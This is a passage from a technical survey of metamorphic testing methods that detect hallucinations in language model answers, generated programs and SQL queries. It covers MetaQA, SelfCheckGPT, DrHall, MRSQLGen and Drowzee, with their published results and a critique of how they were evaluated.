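MetaQA had higher recall than SelfCheckGPT for all four models. For GPT-4o, the strongest model, it caught about half the errors, while SelfCheckGPT caught less than a third. SelfCheckGPT had higher average precision for GPT-3.5, although Yang and colleagues conclude that MetaQA leads in precision throughout. The average recall for Llama 3 is probably too low. It includes a value of 0.259 for HotpotQA, but the F1 score printed beside that value implies a recall of about 0.47, which would raise the average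 to about 0.50.

GPT-4o answered 18% of TruthfulQA's 817 questions wrongly, or about 148. The published precision and recall imply that MetaQA flagged 68 of these errors and missed 80, with 24 false alarms, while SelfCheckGPT flagged 32 and missed 116, with 20 false alarms. For a user who trusts every unflagged answer, MetaQA would therefore reduce the share of wrong answers from 18% to 11%, and SelfCheckGPT would reduce it to 15%.

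Providers charge by the token, a unit of text. For GPT-4o, MetaQA used about 1,586 tokens per question and SelfCheckGPT about 1,888, compared with 104 for the answer alone. MetaQA also used fewer tokens than SelfCheckGPT for the other three models, but still at least 14 times as many as the answer alone. Its accuracy rose by smaller and smaller amounts as mutations were added, and Yang and colleagues chose ten as the best compromise.

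Some of the mutations were faulty. In the brain example, the model was supposed to negate the 10% claim but wrote that 90% of the brain typically goes unused, a double negation that means the same as the original answer. The model correctly labelled this sentence false, but the scoring rule treats the rejection of an antonym mutation as support for the answer. The correct verdict therefore lowered the hallucination score of a wrong answer. When the original answer is correct, the same mistake raises the score, because the model accepts the faulty negation.

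A single faulty negation rarely decides the outcome, because with ten mutations it moves the score by only 0.1. If the model judges every sentence correctly, five negations would have to be faulty to raise a correct answer's score to 0.5. Faulty negations matter more when the model's verdicts are already divided. They also help to explain why results varied more between runs at thresholds above 0.7, where one faulty mutation can be enough to keep an answer from being flagged.

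### Reaching the answer by another route

*Detecting and Reducing the Factual Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents DrHall, a method based on the premise that a hallucinated answer is more likely than a correct one to change when the model has to reach it by a different route. DrHall uses metamorphic relations to force a different route, then compares the new answer with the first.

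Zheng and colleagues count six basic relations in DrHall and three composite ones. These include chain of thought, multilingual voting and the addition of external knowledge. In chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A model that first calls the prime 3691 composite might then try possible divisors and find that none of them works. Multilingual voting draws on answers in several languages, which could help if a misconception is common in English texts but rare in other languages.

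Checks based on repetition, rewording or reasoning steps rely on what the model already contains, so they can miss a falsehood that the model would repeat under any wording. An outside text can contradict such a falsehood, but the check then depends on that text being correct and relevant. SelfCheckGPT and MetaQA avoid this dependence by testing the model's answers only against its own knowledge.

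Wu and colleagues report that DrHall outperformed existing methods, often by a large margin, on three datasets covering both code and ordinary language.

The premise holds better for some kinds of error and change than for others. Zhang and colleagues found that when they only repeated the question, many wrong answers scored as highly consistent. MetaQA changes much more but still missed about half of GPT-4o's errors. In each of those misses, the model's verdicts on the mutations mostly supported its wrong answer.

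DrHall can also correct errors by sampling answers along diverse routes, and Wu and colleagues report higher success rates for this than for earlier methods. Correction is harder than detection because the tester has to choose an answer as well as notice a conflict. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital and only one of five other routes leads to Canberra, the disagreement can still signal a possible error, but a majority vote would still select Sydney.

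### Whether the comparisons are fair

Yang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for both MetaQA and SelfCheckGPT, but the two scores measure different things. A SelfCheckGPT score reaches 0.5 when about half the samples don't support an answer, whereas a MetaQA score reaches it when about half the verdicts go against the answer. A sensible threshold for one may therefore be too strict for the other. In the brain example, SelfCheckGPT would have caught the error with a threshold of 0.2.

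Yang and colleagues varied the threshold. Between 0.2 and 0.7, MetaQA's F1 score was 16% to 80% higher than SelfCheckGPT's at the same threshold. The lead is therefore unlikely to come only from a lucky choice of 0.5, but this comparison still gives both methods the same threshold. A stricter comparison would choose a separate threshold for each method so that both flag, say, 5% of correct answers, and then compare recall. The area measures that Manakul and Zhang used avoid the problem by covering all thresholds. Developers still have to choose one threshold for a product, and they need some labelled examples to find a good one.

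The temperature settings may also have put SelfCheckGPT at a disadvantage. Manakul and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 because the method needs answers that can vary. Yang and colleagues say that SelfCheckGPT did best in their trials at 0.5, but they also report setting every model to 0.1 in all experiments. At such a low temperature, a model tends to repeat the same answer even when it is unsure, and Yang and colleagues attribute SelfCheckGPT's failures to samples that were too similar.

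MetaQA was compared only with SelfCheckGPT, which leaves the source of its improvement unclear. MetaQA both rewords the answer, using synonyms and antonyms, and asks the model to judge it. Judging alone can expose many errors, and a tester could do that with far fewer queries by asking once, "Is this answer true?" Without a comparison against that single question, the results don't show how much the rewording contributes.

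In MetaQA the model under test also writes the mutations and judges them, so a weaker model is checked less reliably. Mistral 7B, the smallest of the four, had the lowest recall. It may have repeated more of its errors, written worse mutations or judged them badly, but the results don't show which of these lowered its recall. A tester could find out by having a stronger model write the mutations while Mistral still judged them. SAC3 uses an extra query to filter its rewordings, but a language model also decides which ones to keep.

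### Tests on newer models

The newest model in the SelfCheckGPT, SAC3 and MetaQA experiments is the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Two independent studies from 2026 have since tested SelfCheckGPT on more recent open models. Neither tested SAC3, MetaQA or DrHall, so the evidence that MetaQA outperforms SelfCheckGPT still comes only from Yang and colleagues' experiments.

In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets with four models from the Llama and Qwen families. They argue that earlier results are hard to compare because each study chose its own models, prompts and sampling settings, so they kept these the same for every detector. How well a detector worked depended on both the task and the model. Detectors that used a model's internal activations could score higher than those that used only text, but they didn't do so reliably. GPT-4o-mini marked the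 answers against the references, so its mistakes affect every detector's score.

The choice of test questions can distort results even more than the settings. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six datasets and found that four of them put a correct answer and a false one side by side in the prompt. A detector can then succeed by picking up differences in wording. On one of these datasets, HaluEval, a simple text-similarity measure reached an AUROC of 98% without using a language model. SAC3's prime-number test has a related weakness, because the word "no" is enough to identify a wrong answer. The MetaQA experiments avoid this problem because the models wrote their own answers.

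Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detectors on Llama 3.3 70B, and a smaller selection, including SelfCheckGPT, on 11 other open models. On RAGTruth, where the model answers from supplied documents, no detector did significantly better than chance. All had an AUROC between 43% and 57%, including SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning. RAGTruth's labels record whether an answer is faithful to the documents, so this result doesn't overturn the one on biographies. A model can contradict a document in the same way in every sample, so MetaRAG, a later method related to MetaQA, checks the reworded claims against the documents.

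The best detectors on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, were two probes trained on labelled examples of a model's activations, with an AUROC of about 91%. One of them, SAPLMA (2023), takes about a tenth of a second per prompt, whereas SelfCheckGPT has to generate ten extra answers. However, probes require labelled errors and access to the model's activations. Customers who use a commercial model over the internet usually have neither, but they can still reword questions and compare the answers.

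## Generated programs: detection rates measured against test suites

Generated programs are easier to compare than prose answers because a tester can run them on the same inputs. The tester can also easily check the comparison's result, since each task in a programming benchmark comes with a test suite, a list of inputs with their correct outputs.

### One relation for every program

The sine equation can only test programs that compute a sine, and nobody can write a relation in advance for every function people ask language models to write. Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, instead use a relation between requests. Two requests with the same meaning must produce programs with the same behaviour. Their method, metamorphic prompt testing, has five steps.

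1. The model writes a program from the original description. This is the target program, the one the user wants to check.
2. The same model paraphrases the description several times.
3. The model writes one program from each paraphrase.
4. A fuzzer, a tool that makes test inputs by repeatedly altering earlier ones, produces up to 20 inputs. It tracks which parts of the target program have run and looks for inputs that reach new parts.
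5. Every program runs on every input. A paraphrase program counts as different if it disagrees with the target on even one input. The check raises an alarm if more than half of the paraphrase programs count as different.

One task asks for a function that takes a list of integers and returns the rolling maximum, which is the largest number up to each position. The prompt includes an example in which 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4. One paraphrase asks for "the highest number encountered so far", and another for the highest integer up to each point. The paraphrases change only the description, keeping the function's name and input types so that every program accepts the same inputs, and the example because altering it would alter the task.

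Suppose the target program starts its running maximum at 0 instead of at the first number in the list. It gets the example right, but for −5, −2, −7 it returns 0, 0, 0 instead of −5, −2, −2. The check raises an alarm if the fuzzer tries this list and at least three of five paraphrase programs return the correct result. It raises no alarm if three of them also start at 0 and agree with the target on every other input.

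Without an oracle, a fuzzer can only detect failures such as crashes and endless loops. It would have missed every error Wang and Zhu observed in GPT-4's programs, because each was a wrong output from a program that finished running.

### Results for GPT-4

Wang and Zhu tested the method on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks that OpenAI published in 2021. They used a November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose programs failed HumanEval's test suites on 24 tasks and passed on the other 140.

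| Paraphrases | Errors caught | False alarms | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 of 24 | 9 | 58.3% | 60.9% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 18 of 24 | 12 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 8.6% |
| 7 | 18 of 24 | 16 | 75.0% | 52.9% | 11.4% |

With five paraphrases, a developer would have to review 30 flagged programs to find 18 faulty ones. Of the 134 unflagged programs, 6 (4.5%) were faulty, compared with 14.6% of all 164 programs. Using seven paraphrases instead of five caught no more faulty programs and added four false alarms, which Wang and Zhu attribute to paraphrases that changed the original meaning.

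They also gave GPT-4 the original description five times without rewording it. Recall fell to 58.3%, so rewording seems to help, but the difference is only four or five of the 24 incorrect programs.

A stricter rule, which raised an alarm whenever any paraphrase program disagreed on any input, increased the false positive rate to 22.1%. Wang and Zhu report that it also increased recall to 83.3%, or 20 errors caught. However, the precision and accuracy they give for this rule are consistent with 18 errors caught, the same number as under the majority rule. The stricter rule may therefore have added 19 false alarms without catching any more errors.

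Wang and Zhu examined the missed programs and found that the main cause of the misses was paraphrases that barely differed from the original. One task was to count the n-digit positive integers that begin or end with 1. Its paraphrases changed little more than "total quantity" to "total amount" or "total number", and GPT-4's programs all contained the same mistake.

The false alarms had a related cause. In one task, the function must remove every number that occurs more than once, so 1, 2, 2, 3 becomes 1, 3. The paraphrases asked it to "eliminate" repeating or duplicate integers, which many programmers would take to mean keeping one copy of each, giving 1, 2, 3. Because the paraphrases were similar, the programs generated from them shared this misreading and outvoted a correct target program.

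Some of the false alarms may also have pointed to real errors. HumanEval has an average of only 7.7 test inputs per task, so a faulty program can pass the suite by luck. If the check then flags that program, the grading counts a correct alarm as false.

### Sixteen newer models

Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4. In 2025, Valentin and colleagues, whose theorem links disagreement between programs to a minimum error rate, tested 16 models, including Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini. The tasks were still easy, and came from HumanEval and from MBPP, a collection of 426 basic Python problems.

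For each task, the model wrote ten programs from the same unchanged description. A fuzzer produced 1,000 inputs, and for each one the team compared the outputs of two randomly chosen programs. They counted an error as detected if the outputs differed at least once. On average, this detected errors in 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks on which a model made errors.

These rates are not directly comparable with Wang and Zhu's 75%, which is a share of faulty programs. Valentin and colleagues counted tasks, including those where only one of the ten programs was wrong.

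The averages also hide large differences between models. The table gives HumanEval results for six of the models. The error columns show how often a model's programs returned a wrong output, averaged over tasks.

| Model | Error on all tasks | Detection rate | Error on tasks without disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4% | 92% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4 | 11.4% | 85% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6% | 72% | 4.2% |
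| DeepSeek R1 | 7.2% | 75% | 1.8% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 6.3% | 30% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.1% | 28% | 5.3% |

For DeepSeek R1, agreement among the programs lowered the expected error from 7.2% to 1.8%. For Claude 4 Opus, agreement barely lowered it. The two models have similar error rates, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference. In more than two-thirds of the HumanEval tasks where a Claude 4 model made errors, disagreement between its programs did not reveal them.

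Rewording the description might have separated some of those programs, but Valentin and colleagues didn't try it. They did vary three other settings, using GPT-4o:

- **Number of programs.** Two programs per task detected errors in 33% of the affected HumanEval tasks and 40% of those in MBPP. Ten programs detected 70% and 72%, and fifty detected 82% and 81%. The cost of generating programs for all of MBPP rose from about $9 for ten per task to $44 for fifty.
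- **Temperature.** Raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 increased detection from 54% to 81% on MBPP and from 56% to 76% on HumanEval.
- **Number of inputs.** Using 10,000 inputs instead of 100 raised detection by only about six points on each benchmark.

Part of the gain from more programs or a higher temperature may come from how the rate is defined. The rate counts every task with at least one wrong program among those sampled. If a higher temperature makes one program in ten fail on a task the model used to solve every time, the count gains an error that is easy to detect. The detection rate then rises even if the check still misses every mistake that all the programs share.

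Valentin and colleagues also propose using disagreement to rank models when no reference programs exist. Ranking the 16 models by the share of tasks without disagreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the share without errors, with rank correlations of 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval. However, ranking by disagreement favours models that repeat their mistakes. On MBPP, DeepSeek R1 had the lowest average error, but Claude 4 Sonnet's programs disagreed least on average.

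Some of the undetected errors on MBPP may come from the benchmark rather than the models. Even when the generated programs all gave the same outputs, their average error was 19%, compared with 5% on HumanEval. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark's descriptions can be ambiguous and its reference programs wrong. If a description doesn't specify how to handle a case, and the generated programs all handle it the same way but the reference doesn't, the grading records an error that comparing those programs can't detect. Valentin and colleagues also warn that their results may not carry over to more complex tasks or to languages other than Python.

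### Database questions and sets of rows

Database queries are in some ways a harder test, and they allow relations other than equality. In text-to-SQL, a model translates a question such as "Which customers ordered something in May?" into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and the resulting query returns rows of a table. A narrower question should often return a subset of those rows, and a broader one should return all of them and perhaps more.

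Researchers applied metamorphic testing to systems that turn questions into database queries before chatbots became common. *MT-Teql* (2020) rewrote questions and database layouts without changing their meaning and checked whether a model's queries stayed consistent. *Validating LLM-Generated SQL Queries through Metamorphic Prompting* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents MRSQLGen, a method that adds narrower and broader questions.

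In MRSQLGen's main example, a user asks for the names of all customers who placed orders in 2024. The model writes a query for orders whose date equals "2024", but the database stores full dates such as 2024-01-15, so the query returns an empty list. There is no error message, and a user who can't read SQL may conclude that there were no orders. MRSQLGen prompts the model with further questions and compares the rows that the resulting queries return.

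| Follow-up question | Required relation | Rows returned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders in May 2024 | Only names from the original list | Bob, Charlie | Violation |
| Orders from 2023 to 2024 | Every name from the original list | Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana | Pass |
| Orders in 2024, worked out step by step | Exactly the original list | Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana | Violation |

The broader question can't expose the error, because an empty list has no names that another list could be missing. MRSQLGen raises an alarm only if more than 80% of the follow-ups produce violations. Lin and colleagues chose this threshold because it gave the best balance of precision and recall in their experiments. Two violations out of three would not be enough, so the alarm in this case depends on further follow-ups.

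The tester also has to get the direction of each relation right. Narrowing the period from all of 2024 to May shortens a list of customers who placed orders but can lengthen a list of customers who placed none. The five largest orders in May may not be among the five largest of the year. A language model writes MRSQLGen's follow-up questions from a rule and a few examples, so a badly chosen rule or a poor rewrite could violate the relation even when the original query is correct.

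To decide which follow-ups to ask, Lin and colleagues first studied 3,968 incorrect queries written by two models. About 78% of these ran normally but didn't do what the user had asked. Among those, the most common fault (39%) was linking tables incorrectly, for example by matching a customer's number to an order's number. Experts spent about 600 hours classifying the errors. For each new question, MRSQLGen looks up ten similar cases in this collection, predicts which mistakes are likely and selects from 26 rewriting rules. It doesn't need the correct answer to the new question, but it depends on a large collection of errors labelled by people.

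### How many wrong queries the checks caught

Lin and colleagues tested five models on two benchmarks, Spider and BIRD. BIRD's queries are more complex. They removed queries that failed to run, since the database reports those errors. They counted a remaining query as wrong if it returned different rows from the reference query. The table compares checks on GPT-4o's queries.

| Check | Spider precision | Spider recall | BIRD precision | BIRD recall |
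|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRSQLGen | 78% | 56% | 70% | 69% |
| MRSQLGen, alarm on any violation | 73% | 57% | 49% | 87% |
| Ten ordinary rewordings | 80% | 45% | 60% | 54% |
| GPT-5.1 as judge | 72% | 37% | 60% | 45% |
| GPT-4o as judge of its own queries | 36% | 7% | 62% | 35% |
| SelfCheckGPT, adapted | 20% | 8% | 67% | 12% |

Rewording the questions, without adding narrower or broader ones or using a collection of past mistakes, caught about half of the errors. The targeted follow-ups raised recall by 11 percentage points on Spider and 15 on BIRD. Both versions caught more errors than GPT-5.1, a stronger model that was given each question and query but not the query's results. GPT-4o rarely rejected its own wrong queries on Spider, so self-judging was a much weaker check there than rewording the questions.

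The comparison with SelfCheckGPT is less informative. Lin and colleagues adapted it by asking the same question repeatedly and measuring how much the text of the resulting queries overlapped. A one-character change, such as ">" to ">=", can alter the rows a query returns while leaving its text almost the same. They didn't test repeating the question and comparing the rows, so the table doesn't show how much better rewording the question works than repeating it.

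Recall was higher for the other four models, from 69% to 97% on Spider and from 71% to 99% on BIRD. It was highest on both for CodeLlama, an open model from 2023. MRSQLGen always had a higher F1 score than the other methods, but not always higher recall. GPT-5.1 caught every wrong query that the three open models wrote for Spider, but 74% to 83% of its alarms were false.

*Hallucination Detection for LLM-based Text-to-SQL Generation via Two-Stage Metamorphic Testing* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SQLHD, a method that first asks the model which tables and columns a question refers to, then has it write the query. Eight metamorphic relations check the first stage. For example, changing "older than" to "younger than" in a question should not change which columns the model chooses, because both versions need the age column.

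Nine more relations check the rows that the finished query returns. In one test, the model had to find the major and age of every student who doesn't own a cat. When the question began with "Show me", the model's query returned 35 rows. Without those words, its query failed or returned nothing. Other relations replace "highest" with "maximum", which should not change the result, or "greater than" with "not less than", which should return at least as many rows.

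One of the nine relations is faulty as described. It is supposed to narrow a comparison and reduce the number of rows returned, but the example replaces "greater than" with "exceeds", which means the same. SQLHD uses the same replacement in another relation, as a change that should have no effect. A correct model would return the same rows both times, so it would break any rule that required fewer.

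On Spider and BIRD, with models including GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, SQLHD reportedly had a precision of 55% to 72% and a recall of 82% to 98%. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper defines a positive case as a query without a hallucination, but its discussion treats recall as the share of hallucinations caught. The figures are comparable with MRSQLGen's only under the second interpretation. Checking a question takes about twelve calls to the model. Stopping early when the first few relations found nothing wrong halved the number of calls and lowered the F1 score by less than two percent.

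A simpler follow-up may miss an error if the model makes the same mistake there. Moore, Verma and Dutt (2026), in *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation*, broke complex questions into a series of simpler ones and recorded where each type of error appeared. Across five models, several types of error in the final query had often appeared in an earlier step, while misused clauses were comparatively likely to appear only in the final query. The study didn't test a metamorphic check, but its results suggest that simpler follow-ups would be better at exposing misused clauses than the recurring errors, because the simpler query is more likely to be free of that mistake.

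### Sensitivity to the wording of a request

The survey by Zheng and colleagues describes three other studies that use similar variants to measure how stable a model is, rather than to check whether a particular program is wrong.

The Turbulence benchmark fills question templates with different values to create groups of related programming questions, called neighbourhoods. A template might ask for a function that returns every number in a list divisible by k, with k set to 3, 7 or 20. The required programs differ only in that value, so a programmer who can write one can write them all. Models solved some questions in a neighbourhood but failed others. A benchmark with one question per problem can't reveal this inconsistency, and a model may pass that one question only because it has seen that version before.

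Chan and colleagues changed the letter case of prompts, duplicated text in them or paraphrased them. Because the task stayed the same, they required the resulting programs to behave the same. The models were sensitive even to these superficial changes. Changing the case or repeating a sentence is usually less likely than paraphrasing to alter the meaning by accident. Case can matter in code, however, since Python treats "total" and "Total" as different names.

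Sarker and colleagues rewrote the formulas in requests for mathematical code, so one version of a prompt might contain (x + 1)² and another x² + 2x + 1. These are algebraically equal, so the relation is closer to the sine equation than to a paraphrase, although rounding can produce tiny differences between correct programs. Getting consistent results from models was difficult. Sarker and colleagues reduced the problem by simplifying each formula before passing it to the model, which removes some of the variation instead of testing for it.

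### Using the variants to write better code

A model may write a wrong program from one description of a task and a correct program from another, so a developer can get better code by changing the description. Akhond and Uddin (2025), in *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent*, use this idea in a system called CodeMetaAgent. A mutator rewrites the task description by paraphrasing it, inverting its logic, breaking it into steps or translating it. A reviewer rejects versions that differ too much from the original, a generator writes code from the rest, and an evaluator runs the code.

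In one example, the task is to return a set of strings that contain at least one of several given substrings. The model's first program, written from the original description, found the right strings but returned them as a list, and it failed the test. The model wrote a program that passed after the description was reworded to stress that the result must be a set. A metamorphic check would have flagged the disagreement between the two programs as a possible error, whereas CodeMetaAgent uses the rewording to get a better program.

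The reviewer uses a small language model to give each new description a similarity score and accepts only those that score at least 0.8. The mutator gets up to three attempts to replace a rejected version. A similarity score may miss the changes that matter most in programming, since "more than three" and "at least three" are close in wording but require different programs.

CodeMetaAgent also makes new tests out of existing ones. If a function adds up a value computed from each number in a list, reordering the list can't change the total, so a test with a known answer yields others with the same answer. In one case the system turned four tests into 15 and raised coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, from 85% to 97%. CodeMetaAgent checks that the new tests are valid by running them on a correct reference program. A benchmark can supply that program, but a developer who asks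 a model to write code usually won't have one.

Akhond and Uddin tested the system with GPT-4o, Mistral Large, GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Coder. The tasks came from harder versions of HumanEval and MBPP and from SWE-bench Lite, a set of reported bugs in software projects for models to fix. Their best reported results were a 17% gain in accuracy and 99.81% coverage. High coverage doesn't guarantee that the tests find errors, because a test can run a faulty line with an input for which the line gives the right result.

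## Questions whose answers are derived from a database of facts

Programming tasks often come with a test suite, but most factual questions have nothing similar. A tester can build a substitute from a database of facts. A program applies logical rules to the stored facts to derive new ones, then turns each new fact into a question with a known answer, so nobody has to write the answers by hand. Because the test compares each response with the facts rather than with the model's other responses, it can catch an error that the model repeats under every wording.

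*Drowzee* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), first posted as HalluVault, tests language models with questions whose answers are derived from a database of facts. It looks for fact-conflicting hallucinations, which are fluent answers that contradict established facts.

### From stored facts to a question

Drowzee takes its facts from Wikipedia and from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain. Each fact is a triple of two entities and the relation between them, such as (Barack Obama, place of birth, Honolulu). Li and colleagues collected 1,647,206 triples about 54,483 entities in nine domains, including geography, health, history and mathematics. Drowzee derives new facts from these triples using five kinds of rule.

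| Rule | Stored fact | Derived fact |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Obama was born in Honolulu | "Obama was not born in Honolulu" is false |
| Symmetry | The novelist Haruki Murakami is a different person from the judoka Haruki Uemura | Uemura is a different person from Murakami |
| Inverse | Murakami was influenced by Richard Brautigan | Brautigan influenced Murakami |
| Transitivity | Murakami is in Kyoto; Kyoto is in Japan | Murakami is in Japan |
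| Composition | Several facts | Whatever follows from chaining the other rules |

The rules run in Prolog, a programming language in which the user writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. One of the test questions concerns the Russian general Dmitry Karbyshev and the physicist Louis Bernacchi, who both served in the First World War. In simplified form, the derivation looks like this:

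```
took_part_in(karbyshev, world_war_1).
took_part_in(bernacchi, world_war_1).
same_war(A, B) :- took_part_in(A, W), took_part_in(B, W).
```

The last line means that A and B were in the same war if both took part in some war W. Prolog finds that W can be the First World War, so same_war(karbyshev, bernacchi) is true. A template for this type of relation then produces the question "Is it true that Karbyshev and Bernacchi took part in the same war?", whose answer is yes. A second template produces the opposite question, whether the two men fought in totally different wars, whose answer is no. A language model polishes the wording.

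Very few texts are likely to mention both men, so a model can't just recall the answer and has to know two separate facts and combine them. This is the main reason to derive questions instead of asking about the stored facts directly, since Li and colleagues argue that direct questions are often too easy to reveal hallucinations.

### Comparing the model's reasoning with the facts

The prompt tells the model to answer yes, no or "I don't know", and to list the facts it used. Drowzee then judges the list. In the Karbyshev example, Llama 2 7B correctly answered yes, but wrote that Karbyshev, who died in 1945, was born in 1960 and had fought in the Chechen wars. Li and colleagues count this response as a hallucination, so their hallucination rates include responses with correct answers.

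To make the comparison, Drowzee extracts triples from the model's explanation and builds a small graph from them, with entities as nodes and relations as edges. It builds a second graph from the database facts behind the question. For each pair of graphs it calculates two overlap scores, one for entities and one for relations:

overlap = items in both graphs / distinct items in either graph.

Two phrases count as the same item if they are close enough in meaning. Drowzee reports a hallucination if the overlap score for either relations or entities is below 0.8. It attributes low overlap of relations to faulty inference and low overlap of entities to wrong knowledge.

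This formula penalises extra information even when it is true. Suppose the database graph contains only Karbyshev, Bernacchi and the First World War. A model that names all three and adds that Karbyshev was from Russia scores 0.75 and fails. With n entities in the database graph, a response that includes all of them can add at most n/4 others and still pass. A larger database graph would leave more room, but a model that gives long explanations is still at a disadvantage.

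Drowzee's published algorithm uses a model's yes-or-no answer only to identify refusals. If the model lists the right facts but draws the wrong conclusion from them, Drowzee can catch the error only if the conclusion changes the graph extracted from the response.

### What the first tests found

Li and colleagues put 7,200 questions to six models. Hallucination rates ranged from 24.7% for GPT-4 to 59.8%, and GPT-3.5 had a rate of 42.1%. Larger versions of open models did better than smaller ones. The team had GPT-3.5 answer 1,440 of the questions five times before relying on a single run, and found no significant differences between the runs.

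Faulty inference accounted for about half of the failures and wrong knowledge for about 40%, with some failures showing both. In one case of faulty inference, Mistral 7B listed facts that showed the 1874 Canadian federal election applied to Canada, then answered no when asked whether it did. GPT-4 classified the failures, and when the team reviewed 100 cases by hand, only about 71% of its classifications were right. Because of that error rate, the results don't establish that inference was a bigger problem than knowledge.

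The models did worst on natural science and mathematics. Li and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained little about many of the entities in these questions, which included numerous astronomical objects. One fact in the database is that the asteroid 4769 Castalia follows 4768 Hartley. The mix of questions depends on what the database contains, so GPT-4's 24.7% hallucination rate here isn't necessarily the rate a user would encounter.

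The team also tried to repair two kinds of failure by editing derived facts into open models. The models answered related questions noticeably better after about 150 edits, but produced many meaningless responses after more than 1,000.

### How well the detector itself was tested

A measured hallucination rate is reliable only if the program that detects hallucinations is accurate. Li and colleagues chose the 0.8 threshold by examining 30 responses from each of the nine domains, and found that it classified all 270 correctly. They estimate an accuracy of 99.6% using Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of another success after n successes in a row as (n + 1)/(n + 2), here 271/272.

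Any method that got all 270 cases right would receive the same estimate. The calculation assumes that the cases are a fair test, but the team used them to choose the threshold, which may do worse on a new sample. If the method had made no mistakes on a new sample of 270, we could be 95% confident that its accuracy was at least 98.9%.

A second test used 100 cases that people had already verified. Drowzee judged all 100 correctly. FActScore, which splits a text into single facts and looks each one up, judged 97 correctly, and the scoring methods of three benchmarks judged between 82 and 89 correctly. Drowzee's lead over FActScore is only three cases, and if the two methods were equally accurate, three disagreements would all favour the same method one time in four. The comparison didn't include any detector that works without stored facts, such as SelfCheckGPT.

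Refusals complicate comparisons between models. Li and colleagues count "I don't know" as correct because they consider it honest. Suppose one model answers every question and hallucinates on 30% of them, while another refuses half and hallucinates on 40% of the rest. The second model's hallucination rate over all questions is 20%, so it looks better although its answers are less reliable. A model that refused every question would score perfectly. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test built on stored facts, gives refusals partial credit of one point out of three.

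### Questions about time

*Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) extends Drowzee to questions about when events happened. The extension uses metric temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "this happens within three years" or "this holds throughout the next decade". Drowzee randomly generates such statements about historical events and computes their answers from stored dates.

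One question asks whether the original *Ben 10* television series aired between one and three years after 2000. If an event lasts from year a to year b, it takes place at some point between m and n years after year t exactly when

a − n ≤ t ≤ b − m.

The series ran from 2005 to 2008, so the answer is yes for any starting year from 2002 to 2007 and no for 2000. Claude 3.5 answered yes for 2000, although it gave the right dates for the series and correctly identified the period in question as 2001 to 2003.

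For a statement that must hold throughout the period, the condition becomes a − m ≤ t ≤ b − n. The Victorian era lasted from 1837 to 1901, so it covers the whole period from 30 to 50 years after any year from 1807 to 1851. It doesn't cover the whole period for 1800, because that period begins in 1830, before the Victorian era started.

Nine models answered 1,800 of the temporal questions, with hallucination rates from 16.7% to 39.2%. Every model did better than on the earlier questions, where the rates ranged from 24.7% to 59.8%. This may be because many of the temporal questions need only one or two dates and some subtraction. GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1 were added to the models tested. GPT-4o's rate on the earlier questions was 28.1%, slightly worse than GPT-4's.

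Li and colleagues prove that their rules give the right answer to every formula, provided the stored dates are right. The proof doesn't cover the translation into English, and some of the templates are oddly worded. In temporal logic, "globally" means "throughout the period", but the template produces questions about whether an event did "globally happen", which most readers would take to mean "worldwide". Another question is whether the Victorian era "finally" comes within 40 years of a given year. For 1850 the derived answer is yes, because the era was still in progress, but in ordinary English the era had already come 13 years earlier. A language model rewrites the questions and may fix some of these problems. The operators "finally", "globally" and "until" produced the most hallucinations, and misleading wording could account for some of them.

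### Equivalent questions from stored facts

*Knowledge-based Consistency Testing of Large Language Models* (Rajan, Soremekun and Chattopadhyay, 2024) combines stored facts with checks that compare a model's answers with each other. Its tool, KonTest, takes chains of related places or musical items from Wikidata, such as Kinawley, Ulster and Ireland, or a song, its album and its performer. For each pair in a chain, it asks two equivalent yes/no questions, in effect whether Kinawley is in Ireland and whether Ireland contains Kinawley.

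KonTest applies two relations. Two equivalent questions must get the same answer, and a model that places Kinawley in Ulster and Ulster in Ireland must also place Kinawley in Ireland. Rajan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Llama 2 7B and Falcon 7B. Of 9,979 valid tests, 1,917 (19.2%) revealed an inconsistency. The rate was 21.0% for equivalent questions and 8.9% for chains of facts like the Kinawley example.

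The contradiction rate depended heavily on whether the two questions were asked in the same conversation. For questions about places, Gemini's answers contradicted each other in 17.3% of tests when the questions were asked in separate conversations and in 1.0% when they were asked in the same one. GPT-3.5's rate was higher in the same conversation (34.2%) than in separate ones (20.8%).

KonTest asks only about relations that Wikidata contains, so the correct answer is always yes and every "no" counts as an error. This makes it possible to count the errors that comparing the two answers would miss. The table counts pairs of questions asked in separate conversations. Its last two columns were calculated from Rajan and colleagues' published totals.

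| Model | One yes, one no | No to both | Share of faulty pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 101 | 112 | 53% |
| Gemini Pro | 90 | 73 | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B | 140 | 67 | 32% |
| Falcon 7B | 74 | 9 | 11% |
| All four | 405 | 261 | 39% |

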